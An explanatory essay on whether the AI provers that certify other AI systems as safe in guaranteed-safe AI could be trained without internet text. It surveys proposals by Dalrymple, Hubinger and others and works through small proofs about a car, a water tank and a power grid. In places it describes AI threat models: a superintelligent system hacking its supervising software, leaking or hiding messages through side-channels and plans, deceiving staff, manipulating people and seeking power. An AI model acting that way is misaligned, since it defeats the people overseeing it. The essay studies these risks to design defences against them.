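# Training safety provers without internet text: the proposal, its benefits and its costs

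## What is a safety prover, and what would it mean to train one without internet text?

A safety prover is an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs that another AI system meets a stated safety requirement. Such provers are part of a family of approaches called guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) because they think testing alone cannot give enough assurance. Tests can reveal faults, but passing many tests is weak evidence about how a system handles untested inputs. Under this approach, people would rely on an AI system only where a checked proof shows that it stays within limits they have written down.

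Finding those proofs is laborious, so the plan is to have AI do it. That raises a worry about the prover itself, because a system that could settle hard questions about power grids or medical devices would be powerful. Some researchers have therefore suggested training the prover only in formal environments, where everything consists of symbols and rules and a program judges success mechanically, so that the prover learns little or nothing about people. An isolated prover is one trained this way, without internet text.

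### World model, specification, proof

Guaranteed-safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a self-driving car, and a much simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the car travels at 13 metres per second, about 47 kilometres an hour. In the world model, the brakes take hold within half a second and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, and a pedestrian standing in the road stays put. The specification is that the car never reaches the pedestrian. The car's controller brakes as soon as a pedestrian is 25 metres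 ahead. The car then covers at most 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 metres before the brakes take hold and 13² / (2 × 6) ≈ 14.1 metres while slowing down, so it stops within 20.6 metres, more than four metres short of the pedestrian. A proof certificate is this calculation written out so that a program can check every step.

On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need almost 49 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but it would rely on a false world model.

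The full-sized version is much more complicated. The specification becomes a rulebook with some rules ranked above others, and the world model has to cover the car's other parts, the road layout, the weather and other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list a range of things each person might do, rather than predict their behavior exactly, in which case the proof must hold for every possibility listed. While the car drives, monitors check for signs that the model no longer fits, and a simpler backup system can take over.

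The guarantee can be a proof that the probability of a violation stays below some figure, or an estimate that converges on a correct bound as computing time grows. It doesn't have to rule out violations entirely. Doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee further. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system stays within its specification. If ε is one in ten thousand and the proof covers a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

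### Why a proof is hard to find and easy to check

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, work with a very small proof system for elementary logic. It has three axioms and a single rule, modus ponens, which allows anyone who has X and "X → Y" (X implies Y) to conclude Y. Two of the axioms are enough to prove that A implies A:

1. A → ((B → A) → A), from the first axiom
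2. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), from the second axiom
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), by the rule, from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (B → A), from the first axiom again
5. A → A, by the rule, from lines 4 and 3

Checking this proof takes a minute and no insight. Line 3 follows because line 2 has the form "line 1 implies line 3". Finding the proof is harder, because it involves introducing a second letter, which isn't obvious from "A implies A". Ota and colleagues' prover has four basic moves (bring in one of the three axioms, or apply the rule), so there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves and about 10³⁰ sequences of fifty. Many of these sequences are illegal, and a well-trained prover skips nearly all the legal ones. A checker only has to go through the fifty steps of the proof it is given. Every valid formula has a proof in this system, but the proof may be very long. Deciding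 whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete, and few researchers expect any method to solve such problems quickly in every case.

The same gap exists for physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 programme thesis of ARIA (the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions. To show that a controller keeps a power grid steady, it is enough to find a quantity, something like energy, that is positive everywhere except at the desired state and keeps falling until the grid gets there. A person or a neural network has to come up with this quantity, but checking that it meets these conditions is far easier.

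An untrusted prover is usable because its proofs can be checked. It outputs a proof certificate, which records an argument in enough detail for a simple program, the proof checker, to accept or reject it regardless of who or what produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker takes a few hundred lines of code. Anyone relying on the result has to understand those lines, but doesn't have to understand the prover or read the proof.

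The best-known proof language is probably Lean, which is also a programming language. The Lean manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. The tools that help people and AI systems construct proofs are separate from the kernel, so a bug in them does not make a false theorem pass. Lean's guidance on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the file.

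Even then, people still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool, the sandbox and the person's wording of the theorem. Kernels are small but fallible, and in July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program pass off a bogus proof of any statement. The wording is the harder problem, because no checker can help with it. For example, Lean would confirm the arithmetic about the car's brakes regardless of the weather. Ammann says that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit.

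### Modelling, proving and acting

*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's earlier thesis (Dalrymple, 2024), distinguishes three easily confused jobs that AI has in this scheme.

A modelling assistant helps people write the world model and the specification, so it needs to know about the world. For the car, it would read brake tests and traffic studies, turn them into formulas and go over the result with engineers. The assistants in Dalrymple's thesis extract data from spreadsheets and design drawings, extract mathematical models from scientific papers, and discuss parts of a model with the people in charge.

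The prover takes the finished formulas and looks for a certificate. By this stage the car is a set of inequalities.

The certified system is the one that acts, which here is the software that monitors the road and controls the brakes. It must at least be able to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, but it does not need to be able to prove anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" for both the prover's search and the checker's verdict. Separating the two matters for isolation because the proposal to leave out internet text applies only to the prover. The modelling assistant and the certified system can be trained on as much information about people as their work requires. Dalrymple's thesis, however, builds the prover, the assistant and the certified system on pretrained frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

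### How such systems learn

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a narrower collection, such as formal proofs.

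In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs and receives rewards, and training strengthens whatever led to good outputs and weakens whatever led to bad ones. In theorem proving, the checker can supply the reward without a human judge. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that every new proof the checker accepts can also be added to the training set.

In self-play, a system generates its own practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse the mathematical version, in which a conjecturer invents theorems and a prover tries to prove them. Self-play is harder in mathematics because axioms leave open which statements are worth trying to prove, whereas the rules of chess fix the starting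 position and what counts as a win. This difficulty is central to *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024). Conjecturers tend to drift towards complicated but unimportant theorems, and Chen and Li propose a way to counter this. Self-play systems can still draw on human text, as the ones that prompted Chen and Li's analysis use large language models.

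### Five degrees of exclusion

"Without internet text" could describe quite different training diets.

| Degree | What the prover learns from | What it can pick up about people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Axioms, and problems it sets itself | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Formal libraries written by people, without prose | Which definitions and theorems people care about, and how they build proofs |
| 3 | Mathematical text and code | Human language, how authors explain things, what people use software for |
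| 4 | Internet text with chosen subjects filtered out | Whatever the filter leaves in |
| 5 | Ordinary internet pretraining | Much of what people have published about themselves |

Degrees 1 to 3 count as training without internet pretraining. The safety argument is, roughly, that a system that knows nothing about people would have little information to use if it ever worked against them. This argument gets weaker with each row of the table.

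Poesia and colleagues' system, Minimo, is the clearest case of degree 1. It starts as a language model with random weights, which could hardly produce a well-formed statement on its own, so a constraint on its output permits only symbols that keep the statement well formed. Given the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory, Minimo then generates conjectures that are hard for it but that it can still prove. When a proof search fails, the method finds something the steps did prove and treats that as the goal, so failed searches produce training data too. Ota and colleagues are just as strict, ruling out theorem libraries, collections of proofs, natural language and outside problem sets, and using human-written problems only to measure the result. An earlier prover, TacticZero, is slightly less strict because it learned without human proofs but practised on problems that people had written.

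At degree 2, the prover also trains on proofs written by people. The obvious source is Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) reports extracting 206,005 theorem proofs from it. Several provers from around 2020 used small purpose-built networks that learned from such libraries. *Graph Contrastive Pre-training for Effective Theorem Reasoning* (2021) mentions one, ProverBot9001, that learned from the correctness proofs of CompCert, a verified compiler. A strict version of degree 2 would also remove the English comments and descriptive names that fill these libraries.

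A model's starting weights matter as much as its training data. The Lean hammer's premise selector, which picks out earlier theorems that a new proof might need, was trained on Lean's libraries, but it started from small models already trained on natural language. It therefore does not belong at degree 2, though its proof data alone would put it there.

Developers turn to prose and code in large part because formal proofs are scarce. In 2024 Poesia and colleagues put one of the largest collections at about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of Python code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a prover at degree 3 that would train on mathematics and computer science in natural language, interact only with a formal theorem prover, and have no significant knowledge of the outside world. A textbook on group theory seems less likely to teach a model about the outside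 world than code does. GitHub holds payroll systems, chat programs and years of programmers' comments to one another, and a model could learn a fair amount about people from those. Thor, the prover that *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) starts from, was pretrained on GitHub code and research papers before being fine-tuned on 2.49 million proof steps in Isabelle, another proof language.

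Degree 4 means training on internet text that has been filtered to remove knowledge of people, including subjects such as human psychology or the supervision of AI systems. Developers often filter internet text for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions filtering to remove duplicates and harmful content, and data curation to remove dangerous knowledge. A model trained on text with only that sort of cleaning is still at degree 5. Even at degree 4, the remaining text will still contain plenty about people, because people wrote nearly all of it.

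Models at degree 5 already produce serious proofs. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a model's training text covers much of what people have published about themselves, very likely including how developers test and supervise AI.

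## Who has proposed this, and what did they say?

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote what is probably the clearest description of an isolated safety prover, though it is only a few sentences long. In the same part of their paper, they outlined a way of building provers that relies on large language models. Parts of the idea had been proposed earlier. Sarma and Hay wanted AI systems that answer only mathematical questions, Hubinger described a system that never learns about people, and Dalrymple wanted to isolate the most powerful part of his own plan from outside information. None of them combined these ideas into a plan for training safety provers.

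### Oracles for mathematics

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can affect the world only through the person who asks, but a very capable oracle might talk that person into almost anything. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, looked at domain-specific oracles, which handle one sort of question and usually serve as part of a larger AI system. They gave computer algebra systems such as Maple and Mathematica as early examples, and wanted to join these to theorem provers.

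Sarma and Hay cite work in which a system combining the proof language Isabelle with Maple proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle can set up a proof by induction, which requires showing that the claim holds at 5 and that if it holds at x, it also holds at x + 1. The second step requires multiplying out (x + 1)⁵, which Maple does at once. Neither program could prove the claim alone.

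Computer algebra systems make mistakes. For example, when asked for the integral of xⁿ, they give xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which divides by zero when n = −1. The right answer in that case is ln x. Sarma and Hay worried that a larger, more general AI could exploit such faults, giving its users answers that are hard to check while it carried out its own plans.

Sarma and Hay were trying to make the mathematical part robust against the rest of the system, and did not particularly fear the mathematical part itself. They list five ways to control a general oracle: lock up the hardware, remove its means of physical action, allow only answers such as yes or no, run it in a simulated world, and reset it after each question. None of these restricts its training data. Training data hardly matters for computer algebra, because people write most of the algorithms by hand. Sarma and Hay's mathematical oracle takes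 questions similar to those an isolated prover would take, but they did not propose keeping it ignorant of anything.

### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Under this proposal, which he calls STEM AI, developers would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's inner workings, to make sure that the model isn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger's main reason is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. For the longer argument, he refers readers to "Thoughts on Human Models", an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant.

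Hubinger doesn't claim that the restriction would give the model safe goals. He expects the best possible solver of STEM problems to have aims that conflict with people's, partly because acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. The hope is that a model that never considers anything outside its problems won't develop such aims. But he points out that it could still build other models to help it, and those might consider the outside world. Developers would then have to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that every such search is limited to the task at hand. He thinks both would be easier without human models, because a system that models agents such as people is more likely to start behaving like an agent.

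Hubinger is fairly positive about what STEM AI could do. Its work on protein folding and nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI would, as well as cures for major illnesses. His serious objection, which he raises against none of the other ten proposals, is that STEM AI can't help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. Alignment work requires thinking about people, which STEM AI is kept from doing for safety. A STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests using it for projects that might help alignment indirectly, such as emulating a whole brain in software, but he is unsure whether this would be possible or would help.

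Part of this objection does not apply to a safety prover, because the prover receives only finished formulas and can do useful safety work without understanding whom the work protects. It would also be much narrower than a STEM AI, which would study engineering and so learn a good deal about the physical world. Hubinger's proposal has no equivalent of the proof checker, so if a STEM AI proposed a new protein, for example, people would have to judge it by other means.

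### Dalrymple's forum posts

David Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", published an early version of his plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed separating three activities: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. AI services called modellers would write the world model, and others called elicitors would help people express their wishes in its formal language. A planner would then look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the world model. A model checker, a program that tests a policy against a specification, would establish how badly the policy could do.

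Dalrymple wanted very capable AI to speed up the checking, on the condition that it could affect only how much work a check takes and never its correctness. He gives branch-and-bound algorithms as an example. To see how they meet this condition, suppose the claim is that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.4 when x lies between 0 and 1. The checker can bound the product by multiplying the largest value of x by the largest value of 1 − x. This gives 1 × 1 = 1 over the whole range and 0.5 over each half, both too loose to prove the claim. Over quarters the worst bound is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which proves it. An AI might advise the checker where to cut. Bad advice leads to more cuts than necessary, but the checker still has to bound every piece, so a false claim can't be proved.

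Dalrymple comes closer to isolation in a footnote to the same post, which says that the formal world model is the sole source of information for the planner at the centre. This strictly limits what the planner is told, since people are supposed to understand and approve everything in the model. The planner would still know a lot about the world, because the model has to be detailed enough to plan with. The limit applies to the planner, and Dalrymple does not specify what the AI that guides the checker should learn from.

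In August 2023 he published *A list of core AI safety problems*, which gives thirteen problems and his hoped-for solution to each. The eighth is that a superintelligent system could hack the software that supervises it. He wants anyone training a model large enough to cause a serious accident to first formally verify the whole computing environment, including its proof checkers. In item 8.3 he adds that they should make execution deterministic to prevent "input side-channels", which are unintended routes for information to reach a program. For example, if a program can read a clock, or if its results depend on which of several processors finishes first, facts about the machine can leak into the computation. A deterministic program always gives the same results for the same inputs, so those inputs are its only source of information.

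A model trained deterministically on the entire internet would still learn as much about people as any other model, and none of the thirteen solutions restricts training data. Dalrymple had raised the subject earlier, in *Side-channels* (December 2022), arguing that developers can keep a task-specific AI ignorant of human psychology, for example, if they choose its training inputs carefully and run it deterministically. This is the closest he comes in these posts to the training half of the proposal, and he was writing about task-specific AI in general, with self-play in Go as his main example.

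In item 10.1, Dalrymple warns that humanlike minds are not necessarily safe, with a reference to Joseph Stalin as the only argument, and advises against relying on such minds for transformative tasks. This advice could count against provers pretrained on internet text, because that pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing. But a system might predict human behaviour very well without having a humanlike mind, and item 10.1 would not rule out such a system.

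Item 1.2 shows that Dalrymple meant to isolate only a small part of the plan. There he wants human-level AI to automate much of the work of formalising science, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and to connect the levels so that people can write specifications in high-level terms. AI that does this has to know a lot about the world. In the comments he adds that people should draft the specifications with AI assistants no smarter than humans. But in item 6.2 he allows "superintelligent heuristics" for finding proof certificates, provided that the certificate checker is itself formally verified.

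Together, these items limit how capable the AI that talks to people can be, but not the AI that searches for proofs. This is perhaps the best reason in Dalrymple's list for isolating the prover, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. Knowledge of people would be most worrying in the system whose capability has no limit.

Dalrymple's own precautions against manipulation are different. He would stop using human approval as the training target, so that nothing rewards a system for fooling its supervisors, and he would leave the world model largely agnostic about human behaviour. When a commenter asked about mass persuasion by AI, Dalrymple answered that the system would accept from a superintelligence only arguments that a plan meets the specification. He conceded that someone could misuse the design by putting in a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The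 resulting policy would then probably try to persuade people once it was running, even though every argument inside the box had been purely descriptive. Training the prover only on logic would not prevent this, because the person misusing it would supply the knowledge of people as part of the problem.

He proposed limits on how complex a plan may be, strict control over who can reach the machines, and hardware that erases its secrets when someone breaks in, all to keep a system from escaping by hiding messages in its plans or deceiving the staff. He judged these measures, together with 8.3, roughly sufficient, but gave the plan as a whole only about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

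The best evidence that Dalrymple expected to use pretrained models is *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan that Kolly and Segerie published in April 2023, four months before the list. They based it on discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread the text. In their account, language models close to general human ability write the world model, pretrained language models supply the first ideas for the policy search, and large language models guide the model checking, which is the prover's job.

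The annex, much of which Dalrymple wrote, includes a recipe for training such a guide:

1. Take an existing solver, such as Storm or Z3, and make it record the choices of its hand-written search rules.
2. Run it on a wide variety of problems and collect the records.
3. Fine-tune a language model on them.
4. Put the language model in place of the hand-written rules.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, rewarding solved problems and giving less reward the longer a solution takes.

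All of this happens in a formal environment, but the recipe starts from a language model, and Kolly and Segerie suggest that people might prompt the guide in ordinary English. If the language model has had the usual pretraining, the result is at degree 5, although a description of the training data alone could make it look like an isolated prover.

In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post saying that his ARIA thesis had largely replaced it. Neither that thesis nor Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes isolating the prover from internet text.

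### The 2024 paper

Dalrymple and colleagues describe guaranteed-safe AI as agnostic about how developers produced the "core" AI system and which containment methods they use. If the verifier can establish that the system, or its output, meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system. This agnosticism applies to the AI that needs certifying, where developers may use a pretrained model and may isolate it, but it doesn't settle how they should train the prover.

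The authors want an AI prover to do much of the verification at a near-expert level without becoming a serious hazard itself. They measure the hazard using AI Safety Levels, a scale from the developer Anthropic. As they summarise it, a system at level 3 substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some low-level autonomy. Level 4 and above, which Anthropic had not yet defined in detail, generally covers human-level and superhuman intelligence. They want the prover to stay below level 4.

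Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of the agent at degree 3, which is trained on mathematics and computer science. It would only add facts to a formal library. During training, it would never come across an action that meaningfully influences the real world, and it would learn to communicate with people only to formalise statements, reason about them and develop related theories. They conclude that this restricts its potential for power-seeking, meaning attempts to gain influence or resources.

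This is essentially the isolated prover, though not by that name, with an argument for its safety. The authors only sketch the idea, reporting no experiment and not estimating how good such an agent would be at proving. They also treat computer science as a restricted domain, which overstates how narrow it is. Its literature covers phishing, user interface design and the training of AI systems, so an agent that had read all of it would know a fair amount about how people behave and how they supervise machines.

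They then outline a much less restrictive training route, drawn from a 2020 proposal by their co-author Christian Szegedy. A level 3 system would index the existing mathematics and computer science literature, formal and informal. Language models of similar ability would extract definitions and statements from it and translate them into a formal language. Developers could get practice data from cycle-consistency training, which translates a statement into the other language and back, then compares the result with the original. A proof-generating agent would meanwhile learn from existing formal theorems.

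After that, the translator and the prover would train together. The translator produces a formal statement and the prover tries to prove it, perhaps with help from a proof sketch in ordinary language. If the checker accepts the proof, and the formal statement helps prove other things as its informal counterpart does, the translation counts as correct and goes into the translator's training data. The successful proof goes into the prover's training data. The test of usefulness matters because a mistranslation can easily be true and provable, in which case the checker would accept its proof.

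Dalrymple and colleagues say one can assume that both models are large language models that can look things up in the indexed literature. They don't explain how this fits with an agent that has no significant knowledge of the outside world. A language model need not learn from the internet, so in principle developers could train the translator and the prover on mathematical text alone. The level 3 system that does the indexing is harder to reconcile with isolation, because Anthropic defines that level largely by the danger of catastrophic misuse, and a system that had read only mathematics would be unlikely to reach it. The proposal reads more naturally if general-purpose models prepare the material and a more restricted model might learn from it, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't commit to that arrangement.

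### Tegmark and Omohundro, and Scientist AI

Two other well-known plans seek strong safety assurances but don't require provers trained without internet text. One is *Provably Safe Systems*, published in September 2023 by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both later co-authored Dalrymple's 2024 paper. Under their plan, AI could write programs and the proofs that those programs are safe, but not the proof checker. Because they rely on the checker, they see no need for a trustworthy prover.

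Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding proofs because they think the models could split proofs into parts much as people do, which counts against training provers without human text. If each added symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs, a proof of 40 symbols is one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If someone can guess a halfway point and prove the two halves separately, each half has 2²⁰ candidates, so the search covers about two million in all. Good programmers constantly make such guesses, because they have an informal argument for why their code works. A prover might be able to learn to do this without human text, but Tegmark and Omohundro give no sign of wanting to try.

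They recognise that such models know about people, and list deceiving and manipulating people, and reading every human text, among the abilities of language models in 2023. As a defence, they propose surrounding powerful AI with hardware that runs a program or carries out an action only if it comes with a valid proof. They also expect the powerful programs people finally deploy to be mostly ordinary verified code, with neural networks used to discover the algorithms and proofs.

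Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 paper, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and they want a system with intelligence but as little as possible of the other two. It would only estimate conditional probabilities. For example, it might estimate how likely a drug is to lower blood pressure given certain trial results. It would have to return its best estimate and could not pick an answer that served some purpose of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail on other, possibly unsafe AI systems, which is close to what a safety prover is for.

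*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the name "Scientist AI" because scientists first work to understand the world and then draw inferences from that understanding. Isolating such a system would defeat its purpose, since a guardrail could hardly estimate what might harm people without any knowledge of them. Bengio and his colleagues want to leave the system's knowledge in place and remove the motive and opportunity to misuse it.

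Poesia and colleagues, and Ota and colleagues, built provers that start from axioms alone. But they were studying how a machine can discover mathematics for itself, which is very different from working with specifications for cars or power grids.

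## Which parts of the work can be done without knowing anything about the world?

Before a prover starts trying to prove that a real machine is safe, people describe the machine in formulas, so the prover may not need to know what the formulas stand for. A water tank is a small enough example to work through in full.

### Proving that a tank is safe

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level. Let x(t) be how far the level is above or below the target at step t. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and a disturbance w, such as a change in how much water people are using, pushes the level up or down:

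x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w

According to the world model, w stays between -0.5 and 0.5, and the level starts within 2 of the target. The specification requires the level to stay within 6 of the target, because beyond that the tank might overflow or the pump might run dry.

The proof uses an invariant set, which is a set of levels that the tank can never leave once inside. Simulations can't settle the question because there are infinitely many possible sequences of disturbances. Here the set is all the levels within 5 of the target. If |x| ≤ 5, the deviation one step later is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 in size, so the level is still in the set. The tank starts inside this set and the dangerous levels are all outside it, so the tank is safe for as long as it runs.

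The only inventive step is coming up with the number 5. A bound of 4 fails because 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 = 4.1, which is more than 4, and a bound of 7 fails because it allows dangerous levels. A bound c works if 0.9c + 0.5 ≤ c and c ≤ 6, so any value from 5 to 6 will do. Finding that range takes some algebra but no knowledge of tanks. The same formulas could describe the temperature of a room or the stock in a warehouse.

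Larger systems have many quantities that affect one another, so the invariant set can have a complicated shape. Engineers describe its edge with a barrier function, which is closely related to the Lyapunov functions that can show a power grid is stable. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to find Lyapunov functions. The models learned from generated equations, using a vocabulary of operators, variables and numbers.

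No general method exists for finding Lyapunov functions, so the team generated most of its examples backwards, starting from the answer. For instance, take V = x² + y² as the answer. One system that fits it is

x′ = −2x − 2xy and y′ = −2y + 2x²,

where the primes stand for rates of change. V then changes at a rate of −4x² − 4y², so it keeps falling until both quantities reach zero. The transformer gets the two equations and has to produce V. On randomly generated polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues' models found a Lyapunov function for 10.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for the best existing methods. They also found one for 12.7 per cent of non-polynomial systems, for which there was no existing algorithm.

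Internet text does seem to help, though. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) compares this kind of transformer with Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model fine-tuned for the task. In the most even comparison, each model proposed the terms of the function and an optimiser worked out the coefficients. Qwen succeeded on 297 of 600 generated systems and the transformer on 263. The gap was proportionally much wider on 109 examples from the control engineering literature, where Qwen succeeded on 85 and the transformer on 59.

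Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of the published answers, since Fu and colleagues could keep those examples out of only their own training data. The two models' later training also differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. The acceptance test combines formal and numerical checks, so an accepted function isn't always proved. Still, a model trained on no prose succeeded on more than half of the published examples.

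### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the real disturbance can reach 0.7, perhaps because the engineers took their measurements in a mild month. If it stays at 0.7, the level drifts towards 7, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.7 = 7. Starting from 2, the level passes 6 at the sixteenth step, so the tank is unsafe. The proof is still valid, and the proof checker would still accept the certificate, because every line follows from the assumption that w is at most 0.5.

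This design stays safe for disturbances up to 0.6, so it has a little room for error. It is more sensitive to the other coefficient. If 92 per cent of the deviation remained after each step instead of 90 per cent, even the original disturbance could push the level towards 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25.

An optimiser could also use up the margin. Suppose someone also asks an AI to choose the controller that works the pump least while still passing the proof. Without knowing anything about tanks, the search would settle on a controller that leaves about 91.7 per cent of the deviation at each step, which lets the level drift almost to 6. Any lasting disturbance above 0.5 could then cause an accident. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post made the general point that anything capable of finding such a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

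Errors in the world model limit every proof about the physical world, and critics of guaranteed-safe AI have focused on them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof didn't cover the rest. Dickson adds that correct equations also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Even in the tank example, knowing that it "starts within 2 of the target" depends on a sensor.

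Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, made a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks adding a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply for the tank. An engineer can challenge the figure of 0.5, and a monitor can test it while the tank runs by calculating x(t+1) − 0.9x(t). If the level goes from 2 to 2.5, the disturbance was 0.7, and the monitor can raise the alarm fifteen steps before the danger. The reply is weaker for a problem like chatbot misinformation because, as Dickson says, the people building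 that world model wouldn't know whose minds to include.

Isolation makes these errors slightly harder to catch. A prover that had learned about waterworks might flag 0.5 as suspiciously low, but an isolated prover would have no grounds for doubting it, so someone else who knows about tanks has to check the value.

### What the modelling assistant has to know

In ARIA's first thesis, people and their modelling assistants do that job. Dalrymple listed the assistants' tasks under an objective called TA2(a), and nearly all of them require knowledge of people or of the physical world.

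| Task in TA2(a) | What it could mean for the tank | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Turn human language into formal language, and back | An operator says the tank "mustn't get anywhere near overflowing", and the assistant proposes a limit of 6 | What the operator means, and how much margin people expect |
| Extract data from spreadsheets, design drawings and charts | Find the tank's width and the pump's flow rate | Units, abbreviations and drawing conventions |
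| Clean the data | Query a week of readings that are all exactly zero | How sensors fail, and which levels are plausible |
| Extract mathematical models from scientific papers | Find an equation for the flow through a valve | Scientific prose, and the conditions under which the equation holds |
| Discuss parts of the model with experts | Ask whether 0.5 allows for storms | What engineers tend to know, and what they might forget to mention |
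| Fit models to measurements | Estimate 0.9 and 0.5 from the tank's records | Mostly the records themselves |

This work would require more than physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Human text also has a safety benefit. The same authors suggest that language models trained on human programmers' code may by default write world models that people can interpret. An assistant trained only on axioms might write an accurate model that no engineer could follow. This would be a serious defect, because Dalrymple's thesis treats the audited world model as the "root of trust" for the whole certification.

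Fitting measurements is the main exception. *On Foundation Models for Dynamical Systems from Purely Synthetic Data* (Ziegler, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) describes a model pretrained entirely on artificial dynamics. It could then predict the behaviour of real laboratory equipment, including a cart with a pole on it and a pendulum on a rotating arm. So this part of modelling may need data about the system but no internet text. However, people cannot audit a neural network, even one that predicts well, and fitting cannot reveal events that are missing from the records, such as a storm.

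### An informed modeller and an isolated prover

The natural arrangement, then, is to give the modelling assistant whatever knowledge it needs and isolate only the prover:

1. Engineers and an informed assistant write the world model and the specification, and the engineers audit both.
2. A simple program removes names, units and comments, and passes the bare formulas to the prover.
3. The isolated prover searches for a certificate.
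4. The proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. If the search fails, the assistant helps the engineers find out why, and they revise the design or the model.

This division of knowledge also works well when people are part of the system. The tank's disturbance depends on when the town's residents shower and water their gardens. The modeller has to know about those habits to choose a limit for w, but the prover receives only the limit. Dalrymple's thesis doesn't make this division.

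#### What the formulas give away

The tank problem reveals almost nothing about the world. It would more or less pass a test that Dalrymple proposed in *Side-channels*, under which an input passes if it would be just as likely in a universe with different minds and physics. Bigger problems reveal much more. A model of a national power grid contains the layout of the network and the daily rhythm of demand, even with every name replaced by a letter. Dalrymple also wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model. A prover working on the combined model would receive a fair amount of information about how people live.

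Neural networks can also leak information about the world, though less obviously. To prove something about a neural controller, a prover needs the controller's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Dalrymple's thesis, the controller starts out as a pretrained frontier model, so its weights could hold traces of internet text. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe specifications that use a neural component to link a human concept to physical states. Such a component might recognise an injured person, for example. It is unclear whether a prover could recover facts about people from these weights, but removing names and comments wouldn't remove those facts.

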